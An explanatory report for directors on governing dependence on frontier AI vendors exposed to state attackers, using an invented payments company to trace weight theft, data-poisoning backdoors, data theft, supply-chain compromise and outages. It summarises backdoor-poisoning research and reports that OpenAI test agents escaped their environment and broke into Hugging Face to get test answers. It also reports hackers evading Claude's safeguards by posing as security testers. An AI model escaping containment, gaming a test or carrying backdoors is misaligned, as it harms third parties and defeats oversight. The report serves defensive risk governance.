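# Board oversight of frontier AI vendors that states may attack

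## Boards, model vendors and state attackers: the basic situation

Board oversight of frontier AI vendors is how a company's directors govern its dependence on outside suppliers of advanced artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, from writing text to writing computer code. A vendor is a company that develops a frontier model and supplies it to others, and there are only a few. A deploying company uses a vendor's model in its own operations or products. *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a memorandum for directors by the US law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that 88 per cent of businesses use AI in at least one function, though that figure covers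 AI of every sort.

Foreign intelligence services have reasons to attack the same few vendors. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic (the makers of ChatGPT and Claude) at or just below the third of five levels on a widely accepted security scale, which would leave them exposed to skilled state hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times also offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news article. Directors of the companies that run on these models have to decide how to respond to a reported weakness when, at the end of 2026, no theft had been publicly reported.

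### What a board does

A company's shareholders elect a small group of people, the board of directors, to direct it on their behalf. The board appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest commitments, and checks on the executives' work. It usually meets a handful of times a year, and many directors of large listed companies have other jobs. The executives, or management, run the company from day to day, which includes hiring staff, choosing suppliers and keeping the computers working.

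The board's side of that division is oversight. The board decides how much risk the company will take, checks that someone competent is managing that risk, and insists on being told when things go wrong. Directors do not configure firewalls or read vendors' audit logs. For AI, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes the board's role as setting strategic goals, supervising management and assessing AI risks across the whole organisation. It also recommends that boards require periodic reports on high-risk AI vendors, including the vendors' security incidents. This recommendation is advice, but directors of Delaware companies have a more general legal duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to act on what it shows.

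The line between management's role and the board's can shift as a company comes to rely more on a vendor. Buying a subscription to a writing assistant is a decision for management. If the same vendor's model later handles every customer complaint and writes much of the company's software, a failure at the vendor could stop the business. The dependence is then a matter for directors, even though nobody brought them a large decision to approve.

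### Vendors, cloud hosts and resellers

A company may get a frontier model through one supplier or several. The vendor trained the model. A cloud host owns the data centres where the model runs. The big hosts are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Google is also a vendor. A software reseller builds the model into its own product, such as a help-desk system, and sells that product. Anthropic's Claude is available by all of these routes. According to Sacra, an investment-research site, developers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own programming interface (which lets one program send requests to another), Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and they can embed it in their own products.

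The route largely determines which company the deploying company contracts with and whose machines process its data. The vendor still matters whoever sells access, because the model is its work. Vendors also depend on other companies. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and that the major cloud providers also compete with it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

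Some companies use a frontier model without knowing it. Cleary Gottlieb notes that suppliers often build third-party AI into their services without the customer's knowledge, so the customer's data may go to a company not named in any of the customer's contracts. Management's list of AI vendors may therefore be incomplete when the board asks for it.

### Model weights and hosted models

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused a long study of AI security on weights because they embody the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make up nearly all of a frontier model's cost. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By December 2026, the most powerful models required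 billions of dollars in investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

A thief avoids most of that bill. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to use it freely. The architecture is the structure of the network before training, and the thief might infer it from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press accounts of leaks at Meta and the French developer Mistral.

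Most companies that deploy a frontier model never hold its weights. They send requests over a network to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's machines. Everything in a request leaves the company's systems, including any document or customer record the model needs to read. Hosting also makes the model harder for the vendor to protect. RAND points out that models that must be online at all times are difficult to isolate, and isolation is one of the stronger protections against a capable intruder.

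### What makes an adversary "state-level"

A state-level adversary is an attacker with the money, staff, time and intelligence access of a national government. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes by resources, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reproduce the definitions. The top two classes fit the term:

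| Class of operation | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Further means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime syndicates (third class, for comparison) | About 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Large existing attack infrastructure |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100, in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Legal cover, interception of communications |
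| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State access built up over decades |

How often states can mount these operations matters as much as their size. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can mount a $10 million operation more than 100 times a year. Even they reserve billion-dollar operations for a handful of targets. A frontier vendor could plausibly attract either kind. An ordinary payments company or insurer would rarely justify a billion-dollar operation on its own, which is one reason its directors may never have had to think about such an attacker.

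Spies can also steal from an AI developer in ways that a firewall can't stop. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Anthropic wrote in its listing documents that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. In response to such threats, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff.

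### Why a state would attack a vendor

One aim of a state attack is to copy the model. A government that steals the weights gets much of the model's capability without paying to develop it. ProtoThema notes that the government could also run the stolen copy without the safeguards the developer applies to the commercial version. Most public discussion of vendor security, like RAND's scale, concerns this kind of theft. It immediately harms the vendor and, in RAND's view, possibly the public.

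State attackers may also want to read customers' data, which concerns a deploying company more directly. A vendor that serves thousands of businesses handles what their employees and customers type, along with any records their software attaches. One intrusion at such a vendor might give an intelligence service data that would otherwise take many separate intrusions to collect. Anthropic warned investors that hackers, including nation-states and state-sponsored groups, could gain access to users' personal data as well as its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

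A state might also want to alter the model so that it gives false answers in certain circumstances, plants a flaw in the code it writes or leaks what it has read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one version, in which an adversary poisons the training data so that the deployed model leaks secrets when triggered. Security staff at frontier companies told them this was a growing concern. Or the state might interrupt the service, in a crisis or as a threat. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that as AI enters critical infrastructure, compromising the AI supply chain becomes a plausible way to cause systemic disruption as well as to spy.

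Concern about these last two aims rests on expert judgement and on what states have done to other infrastructure. RAND's 2024 study excluded the integrity and availability of models, so its security levels do not grade a vendor's defences against tampering or sabotage. That gap matters to customers, who might care more about a corrupted or missing model than about a stolen one.

### Attacks on a vendor and attacks with its model

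News about AI and state hackers often concerns states using a vendor's model to attack third parties, rather than attacking the vendor itself. According to Anthropic, as reported by NDTV Profit, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Bengio and colleagues also cite AI companies' analyses indicating that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

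Attackers who use a vendor's model as a weapon need not break into the vendor, since an account and some skill at deceiving the model may be enough. Their victims need not be the vendor's customers. A company that has never bought any AI also faces this danger, and meets it with its ordinary cyber defences. An attack on the vendor itself, by contrast, reaches companies because they are customers, through a connection they have chosen to trust.

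A state might use AI to attack others or steal a vendor's model, and these two dangers are easy to confuse. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, said that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies with an AI-powered tool called Artex. A few paragraphs later, it said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were vulnerable to theft. It did not report that the vendors had been breached, though a director could understandably read the Artex story that way. The two dangers are linked because a state that had stolen a model could then use it against others without any vendor watching.

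### An invented company: Larkfield Payments

Larkfield Payments is an invented but ordinary company that processes payments for shops and online merchants. It is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. Its shares trade in New York, so it must follow US rules on what listed companies tell investors. Its Irish subsidiary is licensed to provide payment services, has its own directors and falls under European Union law.

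Larkfield uses one vendor's hosted model for two agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. The support agent reads customers' records to answer their questions. When a customer asks about a missing refund, the agent retrieves the payment history, and that text goes to the machines that run the model. Larkfield's engineers use the coding agent, which can change the company's source code, including code that moves money.

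Each of the four aims would affect Larkfield differently. Copying the vendor's weights would not give an attacker Larkfield's customer records, but reading the vendor's traffic might expose many of them. Tampering with the model would matter most through the coding agent, because it could put a flaw in Larkfield's own software that would remain after the vendor repaired the model. An interruption would leave customers without support and engineers without a tool they rely on.

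### Answering for defences that the board cannot see

Larkfield's executives chose the vendor and decided what each agent may access, and its directors oversee those choices. None of them has authority over the vendor's staff vetting, its data centres or the number of people who can access the model weights. Cleary Gottlieb calls the problem structural because the deploying company remains legally accountable while the vendor often has technical control. The firm cites the Federal Trade Commission's action against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, as a sign that a business cannot outsource accountability for AI. That complaint concerned poor oversight and testing of a purchased AI system and did not involve a spy service. The case therefore supports the general principle but leaves open how a regulator would treat a customer if a foreign government compromised its vendor.

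Larkfield's directors can see little of the vendor's defences and have little control over them. According to the RUSI commentary, the buyer of an AI product has little or no view of the weights, the training data or the services that host and update the model, so buyers often trust these without checking them. There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Khaleej Times reported that Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security controls to make attackers' work harder. The company also said that RAND had made the assessments behind the December 2026 story without access to its systems. If a specialist research organisation had to judge from outside, a payments company's procurement team will probably not learn more from a questionnaire.

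Changing vendors helps less here than it would with most suppliers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in an August 2026 risk report, acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated state-backed hackers and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic has an interest in saying this about its rivals. If Anthropic is right, Larkfield's board cannot solve the problem by switching to another leading developer, even at a higher price.

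Larkfield's board can govern the company's own exposure. Directors can ask why the support agent needs full payment histories when the last ten transactions might be enough, and whether a human engineer approves the coding agent's changes before they reach the systems that move money. They can also ask how long the company could work with both agents switched off.

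## How an attack on a vendor reaches its customers

Larkfield's directors can limit the company's exposure only if they know how an attack on the vendor would harm it. An attacker could steal the model's weights, tamper with the model, steal customers' data or access keys, corrupt software that many companies share, or stop the service. Theft of the weights is the most discussed danger, but it would probably do a customer the least direct harm.

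### Theft of the weights

To steal a model's weights, an attacker must gain access to the machines that store or run them, or recruit someone who already has access. Because weights are files, the thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The vendor's service keeps running, and the vendor may not discover the theft for some time.

Larkfield would notice no change after such a theft, because its support agent would still answer customers with the same model on the same machines. The stolen files would not normally contain Larkfield's payment records, because the agent sends those records with each request and answering a request does not change the weights. A company whose vendor has trained a customised model on its documents is in a worse position, because models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Whoever stole the customised weights might extract some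 of those documents.

Stolen weights can also harm customers indirectly. Someone who holds them can search for inputs that make the model ignore its instructions, and the vendor never sees the failed attempts. An input that works on the copy will probably work on the identical model behind Larkfield's support agent. It is hard to say how much this adds to the risk, since attackers already find such inputs through ordinary accounts. The hackers who misused Claude in September 2025 needed no stolen weights. According to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, they got past its safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security-testing organisations.

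A theft of weights is also evidence about the vendor's defences in general, because an intruder who reached the vendor's most valuable files may well have reached customers' data on the way. After news of a theft, a customer's directors should mainly want to know what else the intruder could reach. Larkfield could not learn this from its own records, because the theft would not have changed anything in its own systems.

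### Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking into the vendor's systems. It opens accounts with the vendor, sends a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Developers call this distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly described large-scale copying of its models.

Copying a model by querying it has different consequences from a break-in. The copier gets an imitation of the model's behaviour, not the weights. It sees only the answers to its own questions, so it cannot reach other customers' data, and the model those customers use does not change. The vendor loses some of its commercial lead, but it has a fair chance of noticing the copying because all the traffic passes through its service.

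If someone distills a vendor's model, the vendor's response might affect a customer more than the copying does. If the vendor tightened its identity checks or limited heavy use, Larkfield's support agent, which sends thousands of similar requests a day, could look suspicious to the vendor. That would be a nuisance, and directors need not treat news of distillation as a breach.

### Tampering with the model

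An attacker who tampers with a model usually wants it to behave normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor. The attacker needs access inside the vendor, through hacking or an employee, to change the weights directly or tamper with an update. Poisoning the training data may not require that access, because vendors collect much of the data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

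*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

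In that main experiment, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, but it would be of little use to a spy. In smaller experiments, they planted backdoors that made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive realistic post-training, in which a developer turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

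A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, with up to 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that could operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, a successfully poisoned agent issued a command to download and run a program controlled by the attacker.

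The results depended heavily on the trigger. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request | Rare string that the attacker inserts into the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
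| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the rates after all the clean post-training, with 0.1 per cent poison and the more effective of two poisoned-document designs. With the weaker design, the 4-billion-parameter agent's rate for the natural trigger fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent.

Planting a harmful action seems to take far more text than the 250 documents that were enough to plant gibberish. At 0.1 per cent, the poison amounted to roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the inserted trigger, and the largest agent then issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. A state could produce half a million documents, since the team generated theirs with a language model, but getting them all past a vendor's data filters would be harder. Nobody has published a test of this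 attack on a model of frontier size. Success rose with model size across the sizes the team tested, which is a reason for concern but does not establish what would happen in a model many times larger.

A vendor's ordinary training can deactivate a backdoor planted earlier, but a customer can't assume that it has. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors planted during the post-training of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests (about 90 out of 4,500) was enough for the attack to work on over 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger. A clean round of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. When Hu and colleagues used the same method with data from the same public collection, their attack's success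 rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. This may be because the clean data dealt with harmful requests, which were also the subject of the refusal backdoor, and probably contained nothing to contradict a planted computer command.

Testing the model probably wouldn't help Larkfield either. On ordinary benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

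This difficulty has a mathematical basis. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) recounts a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for any class of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Every customer of a hosted model is in that position. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography already depends on them. The proof applies to an attacker with considerable control over how the model is built, and it is not evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial model.

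The customer has a better chance of catching the backdoor's effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a backdoor may show up as unusual tool calls or outgoing connections if the company logs and inspects them outside the agent's control. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do and requiring human confirmation for risky operations. If Larkfield's coding agent tried to download a program from an unfamiliar address, a simple rule could block it. The rule would not catch a subtle flaw in the code that moves money, and a human reviewer might or might not catch it. Hu and colleagues single out this kind of sabotage as particularly concerning, but they did not test whether an attacker could plant it.

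When a vendor updates a hosted model, it changes the model on its own machines and the customer installs nothing. Some vendors offer version pinning, which lets a customer stay on a named version until it chooses to move. This gives some protection against a corrupted new release, but none against an intruder who alters the machines that serve the old version. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the agent's stored memory, instructions or plug-ins. Larkfield may hold some of those itself and could at least check them for changes.

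### Theft of customers' data and access keys

An intruder on the machines that run the model, or on any system that stores customers' requests, could read those requests. This might be easier than stealing the weights, since a month of one company's requests is probably a much smaller file than a frontier model and easier to copy unnoticed.

The harm falls directly on the customer and the people whose records it holds. In Larkfield's case, attackers could get payment histories from the support agent and source code from the coding agent, and they could take their time searching the code for weaknesses. Larkfield would have little chance of noticing, because reading a copy on the vendor's machines leaves no trace on Larkfield's. Companies sometimes discover an ordinary theft when criminals offer the data for sale, but an intelligence service would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

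An access key is a long string of characters that a program sends to show which customer's account a request belongs to. A thief with Larkfield's key could use the model at Larkfield's expense and might be able to read any files the vendor stores under the account. Larkfield could spot this from unexplained usage and cancel the key within minutes.

Credentials for the customer's own systems matter more. For an agent to look up payments or change code, Larkfield must give it credentials for the payment database and the code repository. If the vendor or a reseller stores those credentials, an intruder who breaches that company could use them to get into Larkfield's systems and reach even records that no agent ever sent to the model.

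By the end of 2026, there were no public reports of a state reading customers' requests at a frontier vendor. The reasons to worry about it are the value of what vendors hold and warnings like the one Anthropic gave investors. Still, unlike tampering with a frontier model, this theft requires no unproven technique.

### Shared software and model repositories

Larkfield's programs usually reach the vendor's model through software that neither company wrote. One example is LiteLLM, a free package that lets a program call many vendors' models in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two corrupted versions of it on PyPI, the public index for Python software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a cybercriminal group, and not to a state. LiteLLM was an attractive target because it sits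 between applications and AI providers and often has access to their keys.

The attackers were able to publish the corrupted versions without breaking into an AI vendor. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), an earlier compromise involving another tool, Trivy, had exposed a publishing credential. When someone installed the package, the malicious code ran and sent passwords, keys and files to the attackers. Programmers and automated systems downloaded the corrupted versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The download total is not a count of victims, since one company's systems may download a package many times a day.

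Customers noticed this attack first. Help Net Security reports that Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the code caused havoc on his machine. Malware that caused no obvious disruption might have gone undetected for longer.

Customers could also have avoided the malicious code by locking their software to an earlier version, but PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases, and three days would have been more than enough to avoid this attack. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless the company exempts them.

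Model repositories carry a similar risk. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to enter part of the company's production systems, then spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder obtained some internal datasets and several service credentials. An automated AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose it was.

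The attackers were OpenAI's own test agents, not a state. OpenAI (2026) said five days later that it had been testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. It identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later attributed the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

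The attack on Hugging Face exposed little customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the intruder. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. It still advised its users to replace their access tokens, which created work even for customers who had lost nothing.

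The outcome probably depended partly on the agents' goal, which was to find test answers. While looking for them, the agents moved into Hugging Face's internal network and its source code management systems. An intelligence service with the same access might have tried to alter a popular model that thousands of companies download. It is unknown whether the service would have succeeded before Hugging Face detected it.

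The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to make the attack public. OpenAI says its own security team also spotted the unusual activity. But Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Such an attack could affect Larkfield even though it uses a hosted model, because its engineers may download datasets from a site like Hugging Face, as may a fourth party (a supplier of one of its suppliers).

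### Loss of service

A state could stop a vendor's service without breaking into the vendor's systems, by overwhelming the service with traffic or attacking the cloud host whose data centres run the model. Customers would notice the interruption at once, but they would not know its cause or how long it would last.

A vendor's response to another kind of attack can also cause an outage. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and apologised to users for any disruption. A vendor that found signs of tampering in its newest model might withdraw it without notice, leaving Larkfield without the service.

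Sometimes the service is running but can't be used for what the customer needs. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intruder's logs with hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. The advice seems especially apt when the vendor is under attack, since customers may not want to send it their evidence.

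The harm to Larkfield would depend on how well it could still work without the vendor. Its engineers could write code by hand, though more slowly, and its customers could talk to human staff if Larkfield still employed enough of them. Switching to another vendor might not work well, because every other customer of the failed service would be looking for spare capacity in the same week.

### What states are known to have done

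Evidence about state hackers' abilities is stronger than evidence that they have attacked AI vendors. On 4 December 2026, the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using the AI tool Artex against US agencies. Reuters relayed the report without confirming it. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected it as disinformation, according to The Straits Times' version of the Reuters story. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the New York Times linked Artex to suspected intrusions at the Agriculture Department and at the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Investigators had not yet established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

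It is uncertain whether China was behind the agency breaches. In an alert of 13 November, the FBI had warned that Artex automates stages of an intrusion and that in some cases intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours, but it did not mention the agency breaches or blame China for them. Artex is open-source, and researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed on the internet, so its use does not show that a particular government was responsible. Gulf News reports that Microsoft separately saw a China-aligned group use Artex against hundreds of organisations, but this does not establish that the same group attacked the agencies.

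Anthropic was more confident when it attributed the September 2025 campaign that misused Claude to Chinese state-backed hackers. Its evidence included the infrastructure they used. Mint reports that the hackers automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Neither campaign, as reported, involved a break-in at a vendor.

As of December 2026, no state break-in at a frontier AI vendor had been publicly confirmed. OpenAI suffered an intrusion in 2023 but did not attribute it to a state. The threat is still plausible, and the lack of confirmed cases gives directors little reassurance, because spies try to stay hidden, a vendor may not detect them, and a vendor that does may have reasons not to disclose it.

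### The five routes compared

The entries on who would see an attack first are mostly inferences from where signs of it would appear. For shared software, the LiteLLM and Hugging Face cases provide direct evidence.

| Route | Harm to the customer | Who probably sees it first | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Little direct harm, unless the thief takes a model trained on the customer's own data | The vendor, if anyone | Whether to have a model trained on sensitive records |
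| Tampering with the model | Flawed code, leaked secrets or hostile commands from a trusted agent | Possibly nobody; the customer, if its logs show odd actions | What agents may do, human review, independent logs, and sometimes when to change version |
| Theft of data or access keys | Exposure of records and source code; possible entry to the customer's own systems | The vendor for stolen data; the customer for misuse of its keys | What it sends, which credentials it hands over, and how fast it can cancel them |
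| Compromise of shared software or a repository | Stolen credentials and malicious code on the customer's machines | A user of the software, or the repository's operator | Locked versions, waiting periods, and what each machine can reach |
| Loss of service | Work stops or slows | The customer, at once | Staff who can take over, and a tested alternative model |

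## How secure the vendors are, and what a customer can find out

Most public discussion of vendors' security uses a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 study of model weights. It runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to a kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. The scale measures less than a customer might assume, so a director who reads that a vendor is "at level 3" needs to know how RAND built it.

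### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, ranging from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the site. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and drew on their views to score how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. They then placed each protective measure at the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the attack it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has all the measures of SL1 and SL2.

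| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, a programme against insider threats |
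| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, including some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

The state-level adversary defined earlier corresponds to SL4 and SL5. A vendor that fully meets SL3 has therefore prepared for attacks by criminals and its own staff, but an intelligence service may still breach its defenses.

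A summary of the study (RAND, 2024) gives one example of the estimates behind the levels. An amateur trying to exploit a flaw in the machine-learning stack, the software developers use to train and run models, might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 security, so the 80 per cent figure is not an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic. An operation counted as a success if it achieved an important step towards the weights, even if several more remained. The figures also describe a single operation, and a state can try again. If ten independent operations each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent.

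The scale is least certain at the levels that cover state attacks, which matter most here, because the experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do. Their opinions varied widely, for example, on spying through stray electronic signals and on whether states hold large stocks of undiscovered software flaws. RAND warned that its estimates might be too low, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they know about never become public.

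RAND offered the levels as guidance and said they were not a compliance regime. It also said that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial. A reported level is an expert's opinion, and two competent assessors could assign different levels to the same system.

### The reported position of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Financial Times report described at the start appeared on 4 December 2026. It relied on two unnamed people and placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered the agency's questions, according to Daily Sabah.

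One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. She once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, and she told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. SL3 is the level at which a developer can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, so a company just below it may not reliably stop them. Several news accounts nevertheless took a rating just below SL3 to mean that the companies can hold off criminals and remain exposed only to states.

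Both companies replied to the Financial Times, but neither reply, as reported by Protothema, gave a different security level. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that it gave high priority to securing its models and protected them with several layers of defence, some of which use AI.

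The evidence for the exact rating is weak, because both sources are anonymous and the companies' reported replies did not confirm it. There is better evidence for the broader conclusion that the vendors could not reliably stop a capable state. Anthropic's admission of August 2026 covered sophisticated insiders as well as state hackers, Gupta reports. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had little reason to exaggerate that weakness. OpenAI's position is less certain, because no comparable admission from it has appeared in the coverage.

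OpenAI had already tightened its security well before this rating. According to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times story, the company kept much of its technology on offline systems, used fingerprint checks for some rooms, and blocked internet connections without specific approval. It had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board in 2024 to help oversee cyber defences. If the later rating is right, these measures were still not enough to protect OpenAI against a state-level adversary.

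Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more tightly and giving fewer employees access. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, quotes her as saying that this would slow model refinement and have a real economic cost. A vendor that took these measures alone could fall behind its rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concluded that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

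Customers should not expect security to improve quickly. Those who use Google, Meta or xAI know even less about their vendor's security, because the published accounts give no security level for these companies. The lack of a rating is not evidence of good security.

### What a rating for weights leaves out

RAND's scale covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, which is probably the attack that does Larkfield the least direct harm (see the previous section). A vendor's level does not directly measure whether an intruder could read Larkfield's payment records or alter the model behind its coding agent.

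A high security level would still give customers some protection. Many of the measures on RAND's list, such as prompt software updates, strong passwords, and checks on staff, protect a company's whole network. An intruder who cannot get past these will have trouble reaching customers' data too.

Other measures work only because weights are large. RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. If a vendor limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to remove one terabyte of weights, but less than 17 minutes to remove a gigabyte of text, which could hold a great many of Larkfield's support conversations. A vendor could therefore reach SL4 for its weights partly through a measure that barely slows the theft of customers' data.

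A single grade for a company also hides differences between its systems. RAND considered five settings separately, including training, internal use, the public service and copies that run on another organisation's premises. Larkfield depends on the public service, but the published accounts of the Financial Times report give only one rating for each company. If Larkfield reaches the model through a cloud host, security also depends on the host's machines and staff.

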